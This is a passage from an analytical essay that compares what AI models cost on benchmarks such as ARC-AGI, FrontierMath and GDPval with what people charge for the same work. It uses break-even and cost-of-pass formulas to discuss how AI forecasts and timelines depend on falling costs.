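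Even excluding Phi 4, the cost of matching GPT-4o's GPQA-Diamond score fell 42-fold in nine months, or about 160-fold a year, compared with 900-fold a year when Phi 4 is included. DeepSeek-V3 reached that level for $0.48 per million tokens within two weeks of Phi 4's release, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it for $0.18 in February 2025.

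## Model costs compared with paying a person

Customers will compare a model's price with what a person would charge for the same task. ARC Prize paid members of the public to attempt its puzzles and games, so its fees give an actual price for human work. FrontierMath has no such record, but multiplying the hours an expert needs by an expert's hourly rate gives a rough price.

### What ARC Prize paid people

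When ARC Prize published o3's results in December 2024, it said that a person would solve an ARC-AGI-1 task for roughly $5, based on what it had paid. At the current estimate, o3's 6-attempt run cost more than five times as much per task, and its 1,024-attempt run cost 912 times as much. ARC Prize expected models to compete with people on cost fairly soon. Ten months later, GPT-5 Pro cost $4.78 per task, less than the $5 fee, but it solved only 70.2% of the tasks. Early in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the two people who had tried the private tasks, at about a tenth of the fee.

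A person needs about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task, so the $5 fee comes to $600 an hour, and online workers have accepted less. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post that questions ARC Prize's human testing, crowdworkers received $10 for attempting five ARC-AGI-1 tasks, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen one. ARC Prize (2025) lists an average score of 64.2% for people on that test. If the crowdworkers did about as well, each solved task cost about $3.30, six times Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost.

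ARC Prize reports a human cost of $17 per task on ARC-AGI-2. Participants received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. ARC Prize set the attendance fee to get people to come, but only 70% of those who registered did. It doesn't show how it calculated the $17, but a $130 fee spread over nine or ten tasks, plus $5 for each of the 60% of tasks that an average person solved, gives about that much. ARC Prize believes people could do the work for $2 to $5 per task. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* supports this with an average time of 2.3 minutes per task, which costs $3.30 at $130 for 90 minutes.

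ARC Prize lists the same cost, $17 per task, for the average person, who scored 60%, and for the whole panel, which scored 100%. At that price, the average person cost $28 per solved task. Nine or ten people attempted each task, so if $17 is the price of one person's attempt, the panel cost around $160 per task.

Models became cheaper than the average person in December 2025. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, which is $3.60 per solved task. People would cost about the same under ARC Prize's lower estimate of $2 to $5 per attempt. GPT-5.5 costs $2.20 per solved task, which is less than people would cost even at the bottom of that range, once their failed attempts are counted.

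The way ARC Prize paid people may have lowered their scores. The same post notes that participants had 90 minutes rather than a fixed number of tasks, so anyone who wanted the most $5 bonuses would give up on hard tasks quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a few participants did this on the games, and that the foundation excluded their sessions. People with a fixed set of tasks would probably spend longer on each one and solve more of them.

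The ARC-AGI-3 games take people longer than the puzzles, with a median attempt lasting 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize reports paying $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $342 per game, 27 times the $12.78 paid per attempt.

However, Astra finished nearly every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by people at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. At that rate, the session fees come to $30 per solved game and the bonus adds $5, so Astra cost about ten times as much per solved game as people did. The private games are harder, so people probably solved fewer of them, which would narrow the gap. But an employer who already had staff at $20 an hour would pay only about $7 per solved game, and Astra cost almost 50 times that.

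### Pricing only the brain's energy

ARC Prize also compares AI costs with the cost of the energy a person's brain uses, which makes people look far cheaper. It argues that most of the fee pays for a participant's time and willingness to take the test, and that the brain's energy use is closer to what an AI's cost measures. Assuming a brain runs on 20 watts, it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours over 90 minutes. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents for each of nine games. Astra's $342 is about 500,000 times that per-game cost.

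Astra's $342 is a retail price, which has to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit as well as electricity, while the figure for the brain covers only energy. A fair comparison would set the brain's energy against the electricity that Astra used, which ARC Prize doesn't give. The brain figure doesn't help a buyer either, because nobody can hire a person for the price of the brain's electricity. But a 20-watt brain can learn these games in minutes, which suggests that machines could get much cheaper before they reach physical limits.

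### What an expert would cost on FrontierMath

Besiroglu and colleagues give the time a specialist needs for a FrontierMath problem, typically hours or days, but no rate of pay. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses $100 an hour for graduate-level expertise, the rate paid to experts for the science test GPQA. At that rate, a five-hour problem costs $500, and a Tier 4 problem that takes a 40-hour week costs $4,000.

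Models cost far less than experts per solved problem. GPT-5.2 at low effort cost about $0.89 per solved problem on Tiers 1 to 3, or 1/560 of the $500 cost of an expert. Astra cost at most $51 per solved problem on Tier 4 if Epoch AI's token limit applied, or about 1/80 of the expert cost of $4,000. The GPT-5.2 comparison overstates the model's advantage because it solved only 27% of the problems, probably ones that specialists would also find easier.

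The human figures also assume the customer already knows the right specialist. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the research-level problems and said they were not in his area and he had no idea how to solve them. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thought that without a true expert in the field, the best option was a graduate student from a related field, perhaps working with an AI and algebra software.

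There is no standard price for paying a person to solve an open problem. In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark run, each solution cost about $10,000, which would pay a mathematician for 100 hours, or two and a half weeks, at $100 an hour. Over all of Epoch AI's attempts, the cost was about $44,000 per solved problem, or 11 weeks of work at the same rate. A paper of the standard that Bloom required probably takes a mathematician months to produce. Three months of work would cost $48,000.

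That still leaves out the mathematician's failures. The oldest conjecture Astra settled had been open since 1931, and a mathematician could easily spend three months on it and prove nothing. If one three-month attempt in ten succeeded, each solution would cost $480,000, but nobody knows the real success rate. Not all of that money would be wasted, because mathematicians learn things from failed attempts that help with their next paper.

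### When trying the model first pays

A customer can also let the model try first and hire a person only if it fails. Suppose the model's attempt costs c, checking its answer costs v, the answer is right with probability p, and a person charges H. The customer pays c + v every time, and also pays H whenever the model fails, so the expected cost is

c + v + (1 − p) × H

Hiring the person immediately costs H. Trying the model first is cheaper when the expected cost above is less than H, which simplifies to

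c + v < p × H

Trying a model first saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than the customer saves on average by not hiring a person. This assumes that the check never errs, the person always succeeds, and the delay costs nothing.

Checking a proof in Lean costs very little, so v is close to zero. On FrontierMath Erdős, c was at most $300 and p was 2 in 68, or 2.9%, so an attempt saves money if H is more than $10,200. Astra is therefore worth trying on any such conjecture that would take a mathematician longer than about two and a half weeks, even though it will fail 97% of the time.

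An argument in ordinary prose is expensive to check. Suppose a specialist would need five hours to answer a question, so H is $500. A model answers it for $1 and is right half the time, but the specialist needs three hours, or $300, to check the argument. The attempt and the check together cost $301 (c + v) and save only $250 on average (p × H), so it is cheaper to hire the specialist from the start. That would be true even if the model were free. The model would be worth trying if it were right 70% of the time, which would raise p × H to $350, or if its argument were clear enough to check in two hours. Extra attempts don't help much here, since each new answer needs another check.

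ARC-AGI puzzles can also be hard to check. If the model returns only a finished grid, a person checking it has to find the rule, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. The check then costs nearly H, and the model saves money only if the customer accepts its answers unchecked. If a wrong answer costs the customer L, using Gemini 3.1 Pro unchecked on ARC-AGI-1 costs $0.52 + 0.02 × L per task on average, against $5 for a person who makes no mistakes. The model is cheaper as long as L is below $224.

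### Cost-of-pass

Erol and colleagues measure a model by its cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one right answer. It is the cost per solved task, worked out for a single question:

cost-of-pass = c / p

When checking is free, the break-even rule is simply that the cost-of-pass must be below H.

A model's cost-of-pass is infinite on a question it never solves, so the team adds a human expert as a fallback. It estimates the expert's price from a typical hourly rate and the time a question takes, and assumes the expert is always right. For each question it takes the cheaper of the model and the expert, then averages these costs over the test. The table gives the best result for a single model released between May 2024 and January 2025.

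| Test | Expert's hourly rate | Time per question | Expert's cost | Average with the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | $33 to $55 | 3.7 minutes | $2 to $3.50 | $0.11 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | $35 to $60 | 12 minutes | $7 to $12 | $0.21 |
| AIME (harder competition) | $45 to $100 | 12 minutes | $9 to $20 | $2.03 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | $100 | 35 minutes | $58 | $8.07 |
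| Tau-bench (simulated customer service) | $20.59 | 6 minutes | $2.06 | $1.22 |

Almost all of the $2.03 on AIME is probably the expert's pay. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, cost 2 cents per attempt and got 77% of its answers right. The test has 30 questions and the team prices the expert at the top of the range, so hiring the expert for three questions that o3-mini never solved would add $2.00 to the average. When models are this cheap, the average cost depends almost entirely on how many questions they never solve.

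The cost of hiring an expert also depends on where the expert lives. When the team repeated the estimate with Indian pay rates, an AIME question cost at most $4.55 instead of $20, and a GPQA question at most $29 instead of $58. The conclusions hardly changed, except that cheap, less accurate models did slightly better, because a failure costs less when the person who steps in is paid less.

Erol and colleagues also tested whether sampling several answers and submitting the most common one lowers the cost-of-pass. Taking three or four votes saved no money on any of the six main tests. Three votes triple the cost per attempt, c, so they lower the cost-of-pass only if they more than triple the success rate, p, which is impossible on any question that the model already gets right more than a third of the time.

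The team acknowledges that its main results leave out the cost of checking answers, and shows how badly this can mislead. A small model that picks answers at random on GPQA-Diamond has a cost-of-pass of $0.00021, far below that of any model that reasons about the question. Its answers are worthless because the customer can't tell which ones are right. The guesser is right one time in four, so at $10 per check, each confirmed answer costs $40. With OpenAI's o1, at $0.25 per attempt and 74% accuracy, a confirmed answer costs about $14.

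### Larger tasks or a larger share of the human cost

Ryan Greenblatt, who built the GPT-4o program search on ARC-AGI-1, distinguishes two reasons why models use more and more test-time compute. They take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Spending can keep growing with the size of the task, but it can't keep growing relative to the human cost, because once a model costs as much as a person, the customer might as well hire the person.

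Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise in proportion to the length of the task until the task nears the limit of the model's ability, and then to rise much faster. More capable models stay in the proportional range for longer tasks. He illustrates this with invented data, and he is guessing when he says that progress in 2025 came mostly from models doing larger tasks at about the same fraction of the human cost. The costs on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath allow a rough check. The human costs for FrontierMath in the table assume $100 an hour for five hours, one week and three months of work.

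| Test | Person, per solved task | Model | Model, per solved task | Model's cost relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | $5 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | $5,211 | about 1,000 times |
| ARC-AGI-1 | $5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.53 | 11% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | $28 | GPT-5.5 | $2.20 | 8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | $35 | GPT-6 Astra | $342 | about 10 times |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | $500 | GPT-5.2, low effort | $0.89 | 0.2% |
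| FrontierMath Tier 4 | $4,000 | GPT-6 Astra | at most $51 | at most 1.3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | $48,000 | GPT-6 Astra | $10,000 | 21% |

o3's extra attempts clearly raised the share, because the puzzles stayed the same while the cost per task rose 170-fold. Most of the rise from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3 is also a larger share. A person takes about 16 times as long to finish a game as to solve a puzzle, but a game cost Astra about 650 times what a puzzle cost Gemini 3.1 Pro.

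In mathematics, the model's cost rises from 0.2% to 21% of the human cost as the problems get harder, which fits the curve Greenblatt expects. The Erdős figure is the least certain, because a mathematician who could settle one of these conjectures in two and a half weeks would cost no more than Astra did.

One objection to Greenblatt's argument is that a model's cost may stay proportional to task length over a shorter range in real work than on benchmarks. A theorem specifies exactly what must be proved, while an engineer spends much of a four-hour task working out what needs to be done. A model without information about the product or its users may try many more wrong approaches, so its cost could grow faster than task length.

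### OpenAI's claim for professional work

OpenAI has claimed a much larger advantage over people in office work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 produced results more than 11 times as fast as industry experts and at less than 1% of their cost. The claim is based on GDPval, OpenAI's test of knowledge work in 44 professional fields. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 70.9% of the tasks, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.

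The 1% figure excludes the cost of checking the model's work and redoing failed tasks. If the model succeeds on 70.9% of tasks and costs 1% as much as an expert, a customer who hires an expert to redo every failed task pays an average of 1% of the expert's price for the model and 29.1% for the expert, or about 30% in all. The customer therefore saves about 70% instead of 99%, even if checking is free. If checking costs 30% of the expert's price, the total rises to about 60%. If checking costs more than about 70%, hiring the expert from the start is cheaper.

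This calculation may be too harsh, since an expert can often fix a weak draft faster than they can redo the work. But work that is better than the expert's can still contain mistakes. OpenAI reported that other AI models found at least one error in 6.2% of GPT-5.2's answers to a sample of ChatGPT requests.

OpenAI also limits its claim of expert-level performance to well-specified tasks, and someone has to write the specification. Suppose an expert could do a job in two hours without written instructions, but needs an hour to write them for the model. The instructions then cost half of H, which brings the total to about 80% of H before anyone checks the result.

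## What a plateau or a continued fall would mean for forecasts

An AI forecast usually names the date when a model will first manage some kind of work. Employers care more about a later date, when the model does that work for less than they pay a person. The time between the two dates depends on cost, and people who predict a "plateau" can mean any of three developments:

- In a score plateau, a model's score stops rising however much test-time compute it gets.
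- In a cost plateau, the fixed-ability cost stops falling, so a task that costs $300 today still costs $300 in five years.
- With a rising frontier cost, scores keep climbing and old abilities keep getting cheaper, but each new ability arrives at a higher price, relative to what a person would charge, than the one before it.

### Years to parity

Suppose a model costs G times as much as a person for the same task, and its cost falls by a factor of f every year. After t years the gap has shrunk to G / f^t. The model costs the same as the person when that equals 1, which gives

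years to parity = ln(cost gap) / ln(yearly fall)

GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run cost about 27 times what ARC Prize paid people per game attempted. The table applies the formula to that gap and three others.

| Comparison | Cost gap | Threefold fall a year | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, per solved game, against ARC Prize's fees | 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, per game attempted, against ARC Prize's fees | 27 | 3.0 years | 2.0 | 1.4 |
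| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, per solved game, against staff at $20 an hour | 50 | 3.6 years | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| o3's 1,024 attempts on ARC-AGI-1, against the $5 fee | 912 | 6.2 years | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Disagreements about what a person costs affect the forecast of when Astra will match that cost less than they seem to. If Astra's cost per game falls fivefold a year, starting at 50 times a person's cost instead of 10 times delays the date by one year. The yearly rate matters about as much, since a 27-fold gap takes about twice as long to close if the cost falls threefold a year as it does if the cost falls tenfold.

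ARC-AGI-1 provides a test of the formula. The o3 preview's 6-attempt run cost 5.4 times the $5 fee, so if costs fall fivefold a year, a model should have matched its score for $5 after one year. Gemini 3 Flash matched it on schedule, in December 2025, for a small fraction of the fee. For the 1,024-attempt run, the formula predicts 4.2 years, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that run's score in little more than one year, for about a tenth of the fee. A cost gap that comes from repeated attempts can close much faster than the usual rates imply, because later models don't need those attempts.

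The model also has to cost less than a person for the customer to break even, because the customer still pays for checking the model's work and for a person whenever it fails. If the model is right 70% of the time and checking costs 30% of the person's price, the model's own cost has to fall to 40% of that price. Once the two cost the same, that takes another 0.8 years if the model's cost falls threefold a year, or 0.4 years if it falls tenfold.

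The formula also assumes a steady rate, but costs seem to fall fastest when an ability is new. If the cost of Astra's games falls tenfold in the first year and threefold a year afterwards, a 27-fold gap closes in 1.9 years, compared with 1.4 years if the tenfold rate continued.

### What each development would do to the date

The formula can't forecast the cost of tasks above a score plateau. GPT-5 seemed to level off below 50% on FrontierMath, and no amount of spending would have solved the rest, so forecasts could only address when a better model would arrive. Tasks below the plateau keep getting cheaper as before. So far, better models have arrived quickly. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in October 2025 and Astra solved 97.6% eleven months later, although Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between.

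In a complete cost plateau, the yearly fall is a factor of 1, and since ln(1) = 0, the formula gives no date. Models would keep the tasks they already do more cheaply than people, such as grid puzzles, and people would keep the rest until a new model changed the price. A partial plateau is more plausible. If algorithms stopped improving but chips kept getting cheaper by the 1.43-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a 27-fold gap would take 9.2 years to close.

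Rising costs at the frontier slow the spread of new abilities but don't stop it. Suppose that abilities appearing this year cost 10 times what a person charges, that those appearing next year cost 30 times and the year after 90 times, and that each then gets five times cheaper a year. They would match a person's price after 1.4, 2.1 and 2.8 years. Affordable AI would take about 1.7 years to make the progress that the best AI makes in one, so it would advance at about 60% of the speed. This threefold yearly growth in cost is at the bottom of the range Gundlach and colleagues measured for the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks. At the top of their range, 18-fold, affordable AI would advance at 36% of the speed.

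The consultancy Gartner expects something similar in business software. IT-Online's *AI inference costs set to soar* (2026) reports Gartner's forecast that the test-time cost of each automated workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. Tokens will keep getting cheaper, but workflows will use many more of them, and often more expensive kinds. Some of the increase would come from larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, so the forecast doesn't show that AI is becoming more expensive relative to people.

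### Cheaper attempts and longer tasks

On long tasks, the price of an attempt may matter less than how often attempts succeed. *Agent Economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a finding of Ord's that an AI agent fails at a roughly constant rate for every minute of work a person would need. The chance of success then halves with every fixed increase in task length, which Ord calls the agent's half-life, h. If an attempt costs c for each hour of human work in the task, and a person charges w an hour, then for a task of L hours

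cost per success = c × L × 2^(L/h)

cost of a person = w × L

The agent and the engineer cost the same when L = h × log2(w/c), where L is the task's length in hours of human work, h is the agent's half-life, w is the engineer's hourly rate, and c is the agent's cost per hour of human work. An agent with a two-hour half-life that costs $6 per hour of human work is cheaper than a $120-an-hour engineer for tasks up to 8.6 hours long. Cutting the agent's cost to a tenth extends that limit to 15.3 hours, and doubling its half-life instead extends it to 17.3.

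In the example, a tenfold price cut moves this boundary almost as far as doubling the half-life does, and prices have often fallen that fast, so *Agent Economics* goes too far in concluding that cheaper models can't meaningfully move it. The cost of checking the agent's work is a bigger obstacle. At 8.6 hours the agent succeeds only once in 20 attempts, so if checking each attempt costs even 5% of the engineer's price, the checks alone cost as much as the engineer.

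The assumption of a constant failure rate may also be wrong. Ord now says a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton shows fairly convincingly that agents fail less often per minute as a task goes on. If so, long tasks would need fewer attempts than the formula implies.

### Ord's evidence that frontier costs are rising

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and forecasters often extend the trend to predict when AI will do a week's or a year's work. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this trend leaves out cost. METR runs each model until its performance levels off, without trying to save money.

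Ord divides the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. If a model's time horizon and cost per task both triple, its hourly cost stays the same. Dividing by hours accounts for Ryan Greenblatt's objection that spending on test-time compute may grow only because the tasks get longer.

Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost on a chart METR had published of time horizon against spending. Each model has a point where its hourly cost is lowest, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra hour of work costs more than the last, until more spending no longer extends the model's time horizon.

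| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost on its hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| o3 | $40 | $350, for tasks of 1.5 hours |

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the engineer's rate, on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. These figures are per attempt, and half of attempts fail, so o3's $350 an hour is closer to $700 an hour for successful work, or 5.8 times the engineer's rate. If costs fell fivefold per year, o3's would reach the engineer's rate in about 1.1 years.

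Models with longer time horizons also had higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the point where a model stalls. Ord concluded that part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that can't keep growing. He compared it to Formula 1, where the cars show what is possible but not what is practical. If Ord is right, anyone who uses METR's trend line to forecast effects on jobs should allow for a lengthening delay between when AI can do a task and when using it is practical.

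The evidence, which Ord calls moderate, is thin and covers a handful of models on a single chart. METR's prices for the OpenAI models appear to have been estimates based on o1's cost, and a later METR chart in tokens instead of dollars shows the OpenAI models closer to the others. The OpenAI models may in fact have been several times cheaper.

### Ord and Epoch AI on reinforcement learning

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* also gives a reason for frontier costs to rise. It estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while most of their improvement came from letting them reason for around 30 times as many tokens.

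Selling more answers lowers the training cost per answer but not the cost of generating each one. If a developer spends $100 million on better training and sells 10 billion answers, the training adds one cent to each. If the developer instead makes each one-cent answer 30 times as long, every answer costs 29 cents more, an expense that Ord says "can't be made up in volume".

More training could in principle replace the longer answers, but Ord estimates that matching 100 times more test-time compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He based that estimate on OpenAI's o1 chart, and a second OpenAI chart, from o3's launch, supports it. In the o3 chart, the score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more training, or roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase.

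Poor returns from reinforcement learning didn't matter while it was a tiny part of training costs. In Ord's illustration, going from o1 to o3 took ten times as much reinforcement learning but might have raised the total training cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In return, o3 needed about a third of the tokens to match o1. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. xAI suggested in July 2025 that the two costs were already equal for Grok 4.

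Ord estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would mean about a million data centres the size of the original, which had 200,000 chips. Ord concluded in October 2025 that one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was probably left. After that, developers who wanted better results from more computing power would mostly have to spend it on longer answers.

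Epoch AI replied on 16 February 2026 that the burden may not last, because each ability gets cheaper once it exists. In its example, an AI first completes a software task for $50,000, while an engineer charges $10,000. The AI would become cheaper than the engineer after about eight months if its cost fell tenfold a year, and after a year and a half if it fell threefold a year. Epoch AI noted that Ord's study of hourly costs couldn't show this later fall because it included only models that were the best available when they came out.

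It also gave two reasons to doubt the 10,000 figure besides the sparseness of the o1 chart. In another paper, the better of two reinforcement learning methods raised scores more than twice as much for the same increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. When o1 came out, reinforcement learning also cost so little that OpenAI had hardly any reason to make it efficient.

A modest improvement in training methods would greatly reduce the extra training needed to match longer reasoning. If training improves scores at a fraction r of the speed of test-time compute, matching 100 times more test-time compute takes 100^(1/r) times more training. That is 10,000 times more with Ord's r of one half, 1,000 with r of two thirds, and 100 with equal speeds. Ord's conclusion that reinforcement learning scales worse than longer reasoning was probably right for OpenAI's models of 2024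 and 2025, but the exact multiple is too sensitive to r to base a forecast on.

Ord had already accepted in the December post that expensive abilities get cheaper, and wrote that users "would need to wait some additional period of time". The two sides disagree mainly about how long users must wait. Ord's deeper objection, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, is that better algorithms cut the cost of each level of quality by about a factor of three a year, but the next level still costs exponentially more than the last.

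Although each step of progress requires exponentially more compute, an exponential fall in cost can keep pace. On a benchmark where 100 times more test-time compute adds 60 points, each tenfold increase adds 30. A customer with a fixed budget would gain about 14 points a year if costs fell threefold annually and 21 if they fell fivefold, at least in the middle of the range. Progress at a fixed price would stall only if costs also plateaued, which does not follow from Ord's argument.

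Ord made a more limited forecast in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of these posts, Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). Adding chips has driven much of AI progress since 2020, and Ord expected this effect to become perhaps half as strong, with a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Ord said that some new way of using more chips might be found. On the day Epoch AI's reply appeared, Ord added that the slowdown might not show at all on a benchmark that ignores cost.

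Benchmarks in 2026 show no slowdown. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in the spring to 99.9% in September. As Ord expected, cost qualifies this result, since Astra's games cost many times what people charge. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reports that recent gains have come more from better algorithms than from larger training runs, so progress may depend less on adding chips than Ord's argument assumes.

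In the same discussion, Ben West raised another objection to worrying about rising costs. OpenAI had argued that its models become more valuable as they become more expensive, and showed its computing power and revenue each roughly tripling every year. A job that takes a person a month may well be worth more than 20 one-day jobs. Ord accepted the figures but doubted that computing power caused revenue. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how many chips OpenAI could afford.

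### Chips and the number of AI workers

The number of tokens a task takes affects more than its price, because it also limits how many AI researchers a company can run on a fixed stock of chips. Those chips can produce only so many tokens a second, so if the same research takes a third of the tokens, the company can run three times as many researchers. AI that helps build better AI would then speed up its own development, which is the mechanism behind most forecasts of very rapid change.

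One familiar version of the argument, that whoever builds the first human-level AI could immediately run hundreds of millions of copies on the computers that trained it, depends on the copies being cheap to run. For $10 million, you could run about 2,200 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the o3 preview's estimated $4,560 per task, or 19 million at Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.52. If the first AI to match a good researcher starts out as expensive as the o3 preview, there won't be many copies of it for the first year or so.

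In OpenAI's more recent Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. At Astra's list price of $50 per million tokens, that comes to $7.40 per agent-hour. At that rate, $100 billion a year would keep about 1.5 million such agents running continuously. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than the list price, but the estimate also leaves out the text the agents read.

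The supply of chips is growing too. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. If algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given task threefold a year, the world's chips could support about 15 times as many AI workers of a fixed ability each year. If algorithmic progress stopped completely, the number they could support would still grow fivefold a year. So a cost plateau would slow the growth of the AI workforce without stopping it.

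AI researchers also compete for chips with paying customers, training runs and their own experiments. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of rising test-time compute depend heavily on whether companies use it to serve customers or in their own training programmes. A rising frontier cost would delay customer use more than internal use. A customer compares the price with a salary, but a company that hopes to build its next model sooner may pay ten times a salary for research that nobody else can do.

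Adding more agents doesn't bring proportionally more progress, either. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that agents running in parallel solve many problems faster but are little better at solving harder ones, and that the gains shrink very quickly as agents are added. Extrapolated to a billion agents, the measured gains fall orders of magnitude short of what models of an intelligence explosion assume. Naam concedes that there are few experiments, and all of them used far fewer than a billion agents. Noah Smith, whose blog published the essay, isn't sure the limit matters much while the underlying models keep improving so fast.

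The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that large groups of agents can do more than finish sooner, although OpenAI hasn't shown what a single agent would have managed with the same number of tokens. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes such groups as a new way to turn test-time compute into performance, "at least up to a point". They could also avoid one likely plateau in scores. Ord notes that GPT-5.6 Sol can hold about a million tokens in its context, and that a longer chain of reasoning has to be compressed. Ord guesses that returns to longer reasoning weaken at that point, which would make several agents better value than one very long attempt. But the agents would also lose detail, because they would have to read summaries of each other's work.

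### How forecasters moved in 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast moved furthest. In 2025 Patel gave 2032 as a median date for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. In an essay of 13 November 2026, Patel predicted AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Patel also said that AIs that match the best AI researchers were "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away", according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The 2032 and 2030 forecasts describe different abilities, so the change is not simply two years.

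A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is evidence about ability more than price, and some of the most striking results came from runs that cost millions of dollars. If AI matches the best experts in 2030 but costs 27 times as much, it would become cheaper than them between mid-2031 and early 2033 at the rates in the table. The best experts are also scarce, and employers might pay much more than a salary for each if they could have a thousand of them.

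Another part of Patel's view depends directly on cost. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes Patel in October expecting, within a couple of years, systems that match people in every kind of thinking and "vastly outnumber humanity". The number of copies depends on the chips. At the Navier–Stokes rate, $100 billion a year would buy 1.5 million agents, and the world's eight billion people would outnumber them by about 5,200 to one. If the number of agents grew 15-fold a year, it would equal the population after about 3.2 years, and with fivefold growth after 5.3. "A couple of years" is a little early on these assumptions, although fewer agents could do as much work because each works around the clock and can think faster than a person.

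Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expects a longer wait, but his forecast has also moved earlier. Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives Erdil's earlier median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

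Erdil's reasons have less to do with the price of a task. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder of Epoch AI, discussed the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. On this view, very capable AI is one of many changes that have to happen together. A tenfold cheaper model would speed up the parts of the economy that are limited by thinking and do little for the rest, so the parity formula gives the earliest date a business might switch, and most businesses can switch years later.

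Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and could double the pace of scientific progress. Ord chose such a wide range mainly because well-informed forecasters disagree. A 27-fold cost gap would add one to three years, which is small compared with that range.
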